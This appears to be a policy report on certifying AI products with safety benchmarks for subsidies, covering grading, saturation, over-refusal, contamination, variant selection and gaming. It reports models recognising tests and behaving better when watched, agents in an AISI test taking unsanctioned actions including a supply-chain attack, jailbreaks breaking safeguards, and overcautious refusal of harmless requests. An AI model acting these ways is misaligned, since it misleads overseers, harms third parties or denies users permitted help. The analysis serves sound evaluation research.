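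Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain the grading. A chatbot's score S is the percentage of its responses that violate the benchmark's rules. MLCommons divides S by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, S*. The reference comes from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the worse of their two scores is the one that counts. If the reference score is 2%, an invented figure, the grades work out as follows:

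| Grade | Rule | Violating responses, if the reference is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | Up to 1% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to below 3 | From 3% to below 6% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6% or more |

Every grade except Excellent therefore moves with the reference. If the small open models improve and the reference drops to 1%, a chatbot with 2% violating responses falls from Good to Fair without having changed. This avoids the years of negotiation that the EU needed to redraw its energy label. But a provider could lose a subsidy because somebody else released a better small model, and it would get no notice period unless the subsidy's rules added one. A Good grade also means only that a chatbot does about as well as small open models. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*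 says that good grades indicate a system is relatively safe, "not that it is risk free."

Scoring errors can also change a grade. MLCommons tuned its evaluator, a group of AI models, to miss as few violations as possible, so it also flags many harmless responses. It makes the same error on the reference system, which Ghosh and colleagues say largely offsets the effect on grades. But the offset is incomplete. Suppose the evaluator wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If a chatbot's true violation rate is 0.8% and the reference system's is 2%, the ratio is 0.4 and the chatbot should get a Very Good. The measured rates would be about 1.8% and 3%, which give a ratio of 0.6 and a grade of Good.

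The Excellent grade has no reference to offset the evaluator's error. With the same evaluator, a chatbot that never broke a rule would still get a violation rate of 1%, ten times the limit for Excellent. No system had earned that grade by the time MLCommons published its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, and scoring errors may be part of the reason. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span several grades, which is a problem if a payment depends on a single grade.

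The prompts are single questions without expert attacks, and grades fall when attackers try harder. MLCommons tested 39 models with jailbreaks, and all scored worse than on the ordinary safety test. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a tool raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps by adapting them to the target.

The latest numbered version of the safety test appears to be v1.1, which added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). The test now also covers Chinese. In mid-2026 MLCommons still listed the jailbreak benchmark as a draft, v0.5, although it had aimed to reach v1.0 in the first quarter. A group is working on a standard for agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. A certificate based on AILuminate today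 would therefore not cover what a model does with access to a company's email or bank account.

MLCommons (2026) also announced an assurance program that would turn its results into a "risk label" for non-specialist buyers of AI systems. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm back the program. A government that wanted to subsidise certified AI would probably consider this label early on.

### Buying a high score with refusals

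A chatbot that refused every request would have no violating responses, so AILuminate's formula would grade it Excellent. MLCommons discourages this by threatening to exclude developers who tune a system to refuse questions on the tested topics. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid it, because few customers would pay for such a chatbot. But a somewhat overcautious chatbot might keep its customers, especially if a 10% credit made up for the inconvenience.

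Current models show this trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but each correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Averaging several refusal tests rewards this excess caution, and adding another similar test rewards it more.

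Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that counts both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones as mistakes, but gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. This weighted score reduces the reward for over-refusal but doesn't remove it. Suppose refusing harmful requests makes up two-thirds of the score. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones scores 91.7. If its developer makes it stricter, so that it refuses 94% of harmful requests and answers 89% of harmless ones, its score rises to 92.3, even though it now refuses more than twice as many harmless requests.

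Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm. It probably is for help with nerve agents, but it may not be for questions about medicines. A certificate could avoid a hidden trade-off by setting a separate threshold for each measure. The model in the example would then have to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests and answer at least 90% of harmless ones, and the stricter version would fail.

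### Model, product or deployment?

A refrigerator leaves the factory as a finished product, but an AI service has several layers. The model is the trained network. The provider's product adds standing instructions (a system prompt) and filters that block some requests and answers. A customer may then build a deployment on top, with its own instructions, data and tools. One layer can be safe while another is unsafe, so the certifier has to specify which layer a certificate covers.

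Existing tests differ in whether they include a product's safeguards. OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* notes that the benchmark can apply to bare models or to complete systems with safeguards. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety filters. This is fair if the aim is to measure what a determined criminal could do, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But a hospital that runs an open model with good filters would get no credit for them.

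AILuminate has the strictest rule. Ghosh and colleagues write that a developer may advertise a result only if the system's weights, system prompt and safety features are the same as in the test. Many businesses that could claim Arbel's proposed credit add their own system prompt, so by AILuminate's standard the product their customers use would have no valid grade, even if the original chatbot had been tested.

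Testing every deployment would be expensive. If a provider had 10,000 business customers, testing each deployment with 12,000 prompts would produce 120 million responses to collect and score. Shorter tests could help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items could estimate a model's score on several benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97% to 99%. They caution that a short test only reproduces the long test's result and does not show that either predicts safety in use.

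They also tried to identify the models behind commercial services from their answers to 500 items, and got 13 of 14 right. An inspector could use this method to notice when a provider replaces the certified model. It detects changes in behaviour rather than in the weights, so it might miss a replacement trained to imitate the original.

What a certificate should cover depends on the hazard. The provider runs the filters that stop people from getting help with weapons, so a certificate for that hazard could reasonably cover the provider's product. Bad medical advice depends much more on the instructions and records that a clinic adds, so a certificate for that hazard would have to cover the clinic's deployment.

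### The case for certifying one hazard at a time

Defenders of benchmarks can accept these criticisms of an overall grade and still argue that a certificate for a single named hazard would be valid. Several recent tests measure hazards separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes separate results for 17 benchmarks, including chemical weapons, biological weapons and cheating by agents. In November 2026, its estimate of the chance that one attempt would break a model's chemical-weapons safeguards was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a benchmark, developed by the company Scale AI with a centre at NIST, that tests whether models help with chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

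Resistance to misuse can be measured in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A dollar figure is easier to interpret than a success rate. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 tries at a 5.7% rate and about 50 at 1.4%, so a fourfold difference in the published rate might mean only an extra hour's work.

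Narrow tests also fit the economic argument for a subsidy, because a government can limit the credit to hazards that mostly harm third parties, such as chemical weapons.

A hazard needs a clear definition before anyone can certify a product against it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks rank models on the same kind of harm. The average correlation was 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A privacy certificate would therefore depend heavily on which benchmark the government chose. Even the high correlation for fraud may mostly reflect which models are strict in general, because rankings for different harms within the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.81.

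A narrow certificate also leaves out most of what people mean by safe. Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, and excludes bias, manipulation and privacy because the right answer depends on judgment or context. That makes the scores easier to defend, but a buyer who sees "certified safe" on an invoice is unlikely to know about the omissions. The certificate would have to state the hazard, the layer it covers and the kind of attack tested, and the subsidy would have to be small enough to match that claim.

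## How quickly would AI models outgrow a certification test?

An AI safety test can measure the right thing and still become saturated, as three of the four refusal tests in HELM Safety already have. A government that ties money to a test needs a rough idea of how long the test will continue to distinguish between products and how long it will take to replace.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

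In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 benchmarks for language models. They began with 61 reports of test results that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. From the 190 benchmarks in those reports, they kept text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and reasonably current public results. They then added benchmarks from highly cited papers and targeted searches to compare different designs.

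The study calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. It gives each benchmark an index from 0 to 1 based on how tightly the top five models' scores are bunched. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

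Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old. This trend is not statistically significant, so a test's age is a poor guide to when it will stop working. The 43% matters more for a certificate, because it means many widely used benchmarks stopped separating the top models in less than two years.

Not all of these benchmarks had hit a ceiling, though, because the index measures only how closely the top models' scores bunch together. LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly, had an index of 0.99 with its top models at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and such a benchmark may start separating models again when better models arrive.

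Keeping the questions secret is a common defence against saturation. The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. Even if secrecy cut the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, a sample of four would still contain two or more saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time. Secrecy stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still build models that are better at the task.

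Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Two sets of reasoning problems, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after long use. Akhtar and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because the crowdsourced benchmarks in their sample were older on average.

Nearly all of the 60 benchmarks test general abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. The exceptions include AIR-Bench, a safety test, and TruthfulQA, which had a moderate index of 0.55. Applying the study's results to safety certificates is therefore an inference.

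### How the index works

Let s₁ be the best model's score, s₅ the fifth-best model's score and n the number of questions. The index is

exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

and SE, the standard error of the gap between the two scores, is

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n ).

R measures the size of the gap relative to the luck in the scores. If the gap is small relative to luck, R is near 0 and the index is near 1.

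On a test with 400 questions, √n is 20. If the best model scores 0.97 and the fifth 0.95, SE is 0.062, R is 0.32 and the index is 0.90, the threshold for very high saturation. If the fifth model scores 0.80 instead, SE is 0.097, R is 1.75 and the index is 0.05.

Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, where the usual formula for a standard error divides by n. They chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have dominated the results. But this means the index understates how well large tests can distinguish models. On a test with 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's official test, scores of 0.97 and 0.95 give an index of 0.56. By the usual formula, those scores are almost eight standard errors apart, which is clear evidence that the models differ.

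The count of 29 saturated benchmarks is therefore rough. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead of √n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. They also report that larger tests are less saturated, but this is partly because a larger n lowers the index for any given gap.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months

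*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how fast scores can change. The index contains 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and floor plans, that professionals had already completed. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

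In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates that result to July 2026 and gives it as 16.1%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model it is named for had reached 41.3% by November.

Suppose officials had based a label on this test in October 2025 and set the top tier at 20%, eight times the best score at the time. The tier would have been empty at first, as EU law requires for a new class A. Thirteen months later it would have held at least three models, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had also passed 20%. Officials would also have had no steady trend from which to predict this. Anthropic's table gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, so more than half of the rise came with one new version.

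Better models explain only part of the increase. By the July results, the testers were also giving agents up to 24 hours per project, larger budgets and a second agent to criticise the work before submission. The test also measures fairly narrow capabilities rather than safety. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI can do a whole profession.

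Scores rose even though the evaluators keep 230 of the 240 projects private. The scoring method can also go out of date before the test does. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, for which human evaluators had found a success rate of 3.3%. For GPT-5.5, the AI judge reported a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators found 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included a crude 3D model alongside an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice that the 3D model is crude. A safety certifier that relies on an AI judge would have to recheck that judge against human evaluators whenever a new generation of models arrives.

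### Do safety scores rise as fast?

No safety test seems to have a series as long and as steep as this one. The available evidence is patchy and points to slower, less regular change.

The clearest improvement appears in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 models. Newer models broke safety rules less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. But *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, found almost no progress between successive versions of a model. Most scores changed by between −3% and +2%, and only one model family improved substantially.

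Some new versions are less safe than the ones they replace. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, including by 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), which tested Google's open models, automated attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 34% against Gemma 3 and 12% against Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, these differences are not statistically reliable.

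The pace differs partly because resistance to misuse depends on how much work a developer puts into it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on a science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. The test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

The pace of progress on the Remote Labor Index is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly models could outgrow safety tests that mostly track capability, as about half of those examined by Ren and colleagues did. It is a much weaker guide for tests of safeguards, which may last longer, partly because products are not reliably getting safer. Because a new version can be less safe than the old one, it should not automatically inherit the old version's certificate, however well the old version scored.

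### Two clocks

Whether a certificate keeps its meaning depends on two lengths of time: L, how long a test separates products after it takes effect, and R, how long officials need to replace it. If they start on the replacement only when the old test has stopped working, the certificate is informative for L months out of every L + R. The share of time during which it works is

L / (L + R).

The table gives this share for three replacement times. Six months is the shorter of the two update intervals that Arbel suggests. Nine months is the notice that US law requires before a new ENERGY STAR standard takes effect, not counting the time needed to write it. Sixty-eight months is how long the EU's label procedure would take if the review took all the time allowed and the later steps took as long as before.

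| How long the test lasts (L) | Replaced in 6 months | Replaced in 9 months | Replaced in 68 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 67% | 57% | 15% |
| 24 months | 80% | 73% | 26% |
| 60 months | 91% | 87% | 47% |

Nobody has measured L for a safety certificate. One year would match the pace of the Remote Labor Index, and two years would fit the many young benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues found saturated. In either case, a test on the EU's timetable would be unable to distinguish the leading products from one another for most of the time it was in use.

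Officials could start earlier and prepare several replacements at once. With a 68-month procedure and tests that last 24 months, they would need about three in preparation at any time. But starting earlier would not keep the tests current. A test that took effect in December 2026 would rest on a study begun in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and might measure the wrong hazards.

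Appliance labels are also easier to rescale than AI labels would be. Officials can rescale a refrigerator label by setting new thresholds on the same scale, because a meter can distinguish 100 kilowatt-hours from 90 as easily as 300 from 270. If every leading AI model scores 97% on a benchmark, new thresholds can't separate them. Someone has to write harder questions, and then scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes this problem for capability tests. The leading models passed 90% on different benchmarks at different times between 2020 and 2025, so the set of tests that can still separate models keeps changing.

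Software can speed up the rewriting of a test. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) succeeds the 2024 safety test AIR-Bench. AI models search new laws and policies for hazards that the test does not cover, then write, criticise and translate prompts for them, and people check the work at certain points. The first update raised the number of risks from 314 to 335. The additions include the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks, so a test's coverage can become outdated even while models' scores on it remain spread out.

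However, replacing the prompts quickly did not restore the test's ability to distinguish between the top-scoring models. Of the 14 models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both the 2024 prompts and the new ones. Their scores on the new prompts were perfect because filters in their developers' services blocked every prompt before the model could answer. Across all the models, the new prompts lowered scores by an average of only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A certifier could publish an update like this every few months and still be unable to tell the two leading products apart.

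### When does saturation matter?

Chance differences in test scores matter a great deal if the subsidy depends on a ranking. Suppose two equally safe models would each pass 96% of all possible prompts. Their scores on a 400-prompt test will typically differ by about one percentage point through luck alone, so a larger credit for the higher scorer would reward luck.

A pass-or-fail floor can remain useful after a test saturates. If the floor is 80%, both models pass, as they should. A brake test is worth keeping even if every car on sale passes it, because the next car might not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI evaluation, similarly concludes that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter when it can no longer reliably rank the best models.

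A floor stays useful only as long as some products could fail it. That seems easily true of AI today. Two models had perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live*, but Mistral Large scored 0.17 and DeepSeek R1 0.48. New developers keep entering the market, and because successor models have a mixed record, even an established provider could drop below a floor it once cleared.

The test must also remain valid, and the 2024 prompts did less well on this. With a floor of 0.80, they would have certified four of the 14 models, including Kimi K2 at 0.81. On the new prompts in English, Kimi K2 scored 0.62 and only three models would have passed. The old test still separated products, but it would have certified one that gave way when requests were more realistic. Officials who watch only the share of models that pass would not notice this failure.

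A high average can also hide serious failures. GPT-5.0 had the best score on *HelpBench*, 87%, yet 156 of its 2,250 answers, or 7%, scored below 65%. *HelpBench* does not treat the benchmark as saturated, because some of the poor answers in the study were harmful. For a safety floor, the number of serious failures is often more useful than the average.

Counting failures also shows how a larger test can stay useful for longer. A model that fails 1% of the time is twice as dangerous as one that fails 0.5% of the time, but their pass rates, 99% and 99.5%, look almost the same. On 400 prompts, the expected failures are four and two, a difference that could easily be luck. On 12,000 prompts, they are 120 and 60, a clear difference. This works only if the scorer makes few mistakes, because safe answers wrongly flagged as failures would shrink the twofold difference, as they can with AILuminate's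 grades.

### Tests in which the attacker improves too

A fixed list of prompts gets easier as developers adapt to it, but a test in which skilled people attack each new product afresh can get harder as the products improve. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes of expert time to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. It had still broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the institute's testers took six hours to develop an attack that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried.

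Experts can break the safeguards on all of these systems, so a pass-or-fail test of whether they can do so would not distinguish between the systems. The time an attack takes differs about fortyfold across them. Attack time and cost in dollars also have no upper limit, whereas a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

The attackers' tools are improving as well. The length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, according to the UK AI Security Institute. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break this year might take one hour next year. The test result would reflect the danger people actually face, but a provider could lose its grade without changing its product, and grades from different years would not be comparable.

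Testers also need to develop new attacks, which makes such tests expensive. In the Gemma study, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that produced harmful content from one generation of the model also worked on another. A certifier that reused last year's successful attacks would find nearly every new model safe. Developers also change their safeguards after a test. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's attack, and a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

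Even on an open-ended scale, the tester's budget limits how strong a safeguard the test can measure. For the two products whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the testers found no attack that worked across the board for less than an estimated $14,000. Such an attack could cost $15,000 for one product and $1 million for the other. To find out which is safer, the testers would have to spend more, and keep increasing their spending as safeguards improve.

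## How could an AI developer pass without making its product safer?

A model can pass a test without being any safer than before, even if the test measures the right hazard and still distinguishes between products. The developer can train the model on the test questions, submit many versions and report the best score, or sell a different version from the one it submitted. The model may also behave better in a test than in use, without anyone at the company planning it.

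### When the questions leak

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, argue that contamination is more plausible when a safety test is public and its questions never change, but they do not measure how often it happens.

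Suppose a model would pass a share s of questions it had never seen, and always passes the ones it saw in training. If a share f of the test has leaked, its score is

f + (1 − f)s.

If s is 80% and a quarter of the test has leaked, the model scores 85%. It would meet an 85% threshold that it should have missed by five points.

Keeping test questions private prevents this kind of gaming only until the first test, because a certifier that sends the questions to a model through the developer's own service gives the developer a copy. This already happens on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer running its own model there can collect every prompt users send to it. When Cohere, the AI company behind much of the study, ran three variants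 instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

A certifier could forbid developers from storing the questions, or run the model on machines that the developer cannot read. The safest rule is to use each private question only once, because this does not depend on anyone keeping a promise, but it requires a steady supply of new questions.

### Training for the style of the test

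A developer can raise its score on a test without seeing the questions by training on similar ones. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed budget and varied only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.

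Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. The objection is fair, but a safety certificate would probably look more like ArenaHard, with a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge.

A model can also pass a test without any special training because the test happens to word its requests in a way that favors the model. To test privacy, Deniz and colleagues put invented personal details into legal and medical documents and tried to extract them with six kinds of request. GPT-5 mini never revealed the details when the request looked like a database query, but revealed them 93.4% of the time when asked to paraphrase the document. It would have received a perfect score on a certification test that used only database queries.

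The certifier can remedy this by varying the form of the requests, scoring each form separately and requiring a pass on all of them. A developer that cannot predict the form has more reason to train against the hazard itself.

### What fresh questions reveal

A certifier can look for leaks and narrow training by comparing a fixed test with a newly written one. Deniz and colleagues did this with a system that generates new questions from outside sources, such as Wikipedia and a database of AI incidents, and checks that they stay on topic. The table shows how far 20 models moved in the rankings. The last two columns give the approximate share of model pairs that two tests ranked in the same order.

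| What the test measures | Average shift in places | Largest shift | Same order, fixed and fresh test | Same order, two fresh tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 2.65 | 7 | 82% | 93% |
| Stating false facts | 3.50 | 9 | 78% | 87% |
| Safety | 6.95 | – | 49% | 97% |

The large shift in the safety ranking came mainly from the way the fixed test combined its parts. For comparison, shuffling 20 models at random would move them by 6.65 places on average. The fixed test averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two that scan their answers for harmful language, and models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second. With the seven refusal tests alone, about 84% of model pairs kept their order.

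Smaller shifts do not prove gaming either. Two fresh tests of over-refusal disagree on about 7% of pairs, so some movement is noise. The system also picks hard questions that separate models, whereas scores on an old test may be so close that tiny differences decide the ranking. GPT-4o fell seven places on over-refusal even though its score rose from 94.4% to 96.1%, because other models improved more.

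To identify gaming, a certifier would need fresh questions that match the old ones in subject, difficulty and scoring. It could then compare new models with models trained before the old test came out. Suppose the older models score two points lower on the fresh questions than on the old ones, and a new model scores nine points lower. The two-point drop probably reflects a small difference in difficulty, but the new model's additional seven-point drop would justify an investigation.

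### Trying many versions and reporting the best

Arena let developers test variants anonymously and published scores only for models they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Luck alone makes the best of several scores too high. Cohere entered the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. But a developer that keeps only the higher score benefits from that noise.

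Estimates differ on how much a developer gains by testing several variants and reporting only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena says the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which it says disappears as new votes come in. A certification test held only once has no later votes to correct the score.

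Suppose a certificate requires a score of 80% on a 400-prompt test, and a model would pass 78% of all possible prompts. The model has an 18.3% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer can take the test ten times with independent results, the chance of passing at least once is about 87%.

Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten variants usually amount to fewer than ten independent tries. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 variants can amount to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are. They also checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to count as statistical evidence, even assuming that nobody had tried hidden variants. One of the other three leads would also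 be too small if the developer had tried just three hidden variants.

Choosing among variants is not always gaming, because customers benefit if the variants really differ and the developer sells the safest one. A certifier can keep that benefit by retesting the chosen variant on new prompts. In the example, a retest cuts the chance that the 78% model passes from 87% to about 16%. A longer test works better still, since that model would almost never reach 80% on 12,000 prompts.

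Arena has adopted part of this remedy. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several variants privately, but treats a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

### Certifying one version and selling another

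The Llama 4 release also showed that a developer can submit a different version of its product for testing than the one customers get. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and added the publicly released version to the site.

Arena now requires developers that test a model there before its public release to confirm in writing that the public version is identical. If the versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. This confirmation is self-certification, so it needs checking. That is easy for an open-weight model, because anyone can compare the files, but for a closed service the certifier has to compare the answers the two versions give.

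A product that matches the tested version on the day of certification can change later. Deniz and colleagues recorded the exact name of each commercial model and when they tested it, because providers may update models without notice. Many updates are harmless or make the model safer, so cancelling the certificate after every change would discourage developers from fixing security problems.

Regular short tests through an ordinary customer account would catch large changes. Suppose a certified model refuses 90% of harmful requests and an update lowers this to 80%. About 100 prompts would give a 90% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Noticing a drop from 99% to 98% would take about 1,200 prompts. Weekly tests would produce two or three false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to a longer test before anyone loses a credit.

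### Models that recognise a test

Retesting the version on sale does not help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Models' ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, appears to be growing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.50, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

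These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they do it unprompted or act on the result. The real conversations came from public collections and may differ from what a provider's customers send.

Models also sometimes mention, while working on a task, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document about the model's safety testing, which reported that the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also warn that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

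A model that recognises a test may behave better because it is being observed, or worse because it treats nothing in the test as real. In several experiments that Li and colleagues cite, researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering its internal signals of being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the kind of test also matters, and that models are more likely to comply with a request when they classify it as a test of their capabilities. A safety score can therefore be too high or too low.

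A test with internet access can also affect people outside it, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents it was testing with internet access, and with some safety filters switched off, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). If an agent attacks because it believes its targets are invented, the attack is weak evidence of what it would do to targets it knew to be real.

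Good test results can also be hard to interpret. If a new model attacks less often than its predecessor in the same test, but its output more often mentions being tested, the lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the model is safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

A model can learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect laboratory tests. Li and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being evaluated during training meant only to improve its capabilities. A developer may then submit its model in good faith and receive a misleading score, and a fine that requires proof of intent would not apply.

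Subsidies could still make the problem worse by encouraging a developer to train many variants and sell the one with the best safety score. The developer may unknowingly choose one that behaves well mainly in tests. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of the prompts in a test as test prompts and passes 95% of those, but passes only 70% of the others. Its score is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, customers get a model that performs at the 70% level. A certifier could measure this gap if it knew which prompts the model had recognised, but a model may recognise a prompt without saying so.

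Rewording a test may not stop models from recognising it. In experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that signs of evaluation awareness survived rewriting. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A certifier could also build tests from real conversations and compare certified models' test results with their record in actual use. None of these measures fully solves the problem.

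### What would gaming cost an AI developer?

Deliberate gaming is a cheaper way for an AI developer to pass than real improvement if G + pF is less than C, where G is the cost of gaming, p the chance of detection, F the penalty and C the cost of real improvement. The same condition applies to appliance makers and carmakers, with different figures.

Suppose a developer has $2 billion a year in eligible sales, so a 10% credit is worth $200 million. If the developer can raise its prices enough to capture half of that, the certificate brings it $100 million. Let real improvement cost $60 million and gaming $5 million, with a 10% chance of detection. The developer gains $40 million by improving its product, or $95 million minus the expected penalty by gaming. Honesty is cheaper only if

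F > (C − G) / p = ($60 million − $5 million) / 0.10 = $550 million.

Even if the developer had to repay the full $200 million credit, the expected cost of gaming would be $25 million, less than half the cost of real improvement. Better detection would help more. At a 27.5% chance of detection, repaying $200 million would just remove the advantage of gaming, and at 50%, a penalty of $110 million would be enough.

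These figures are invented, and the cost of gaming is the hardest to estimate. It could be very low, because developers already train many variants and receive the prompts that testers send to their services. Unlike a carmaker, which had to prepare a special car for the laboratory, an AI developer may only have to choose which score to report.

A smaller developer might not be able to profit from certification honestly. With $200 million in eligible sales and the same share of the credit, it would gain $10 million from a certificate, but actually making its product safer would cost $60 million. Gaming would still be profitable unless the penalty exceeded $50 million.

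### Would a developer risk its reputation?

Arbel was writing about research credits when he called gaming a modest safety subsidy "economically irrational", partly because of the risk to a lab's reputation. For a buyer's credit, the penalty F includes business lost through a damaged reputation, so in the example the fine and the lost business together would have to exceed $550 million to deter gaming.

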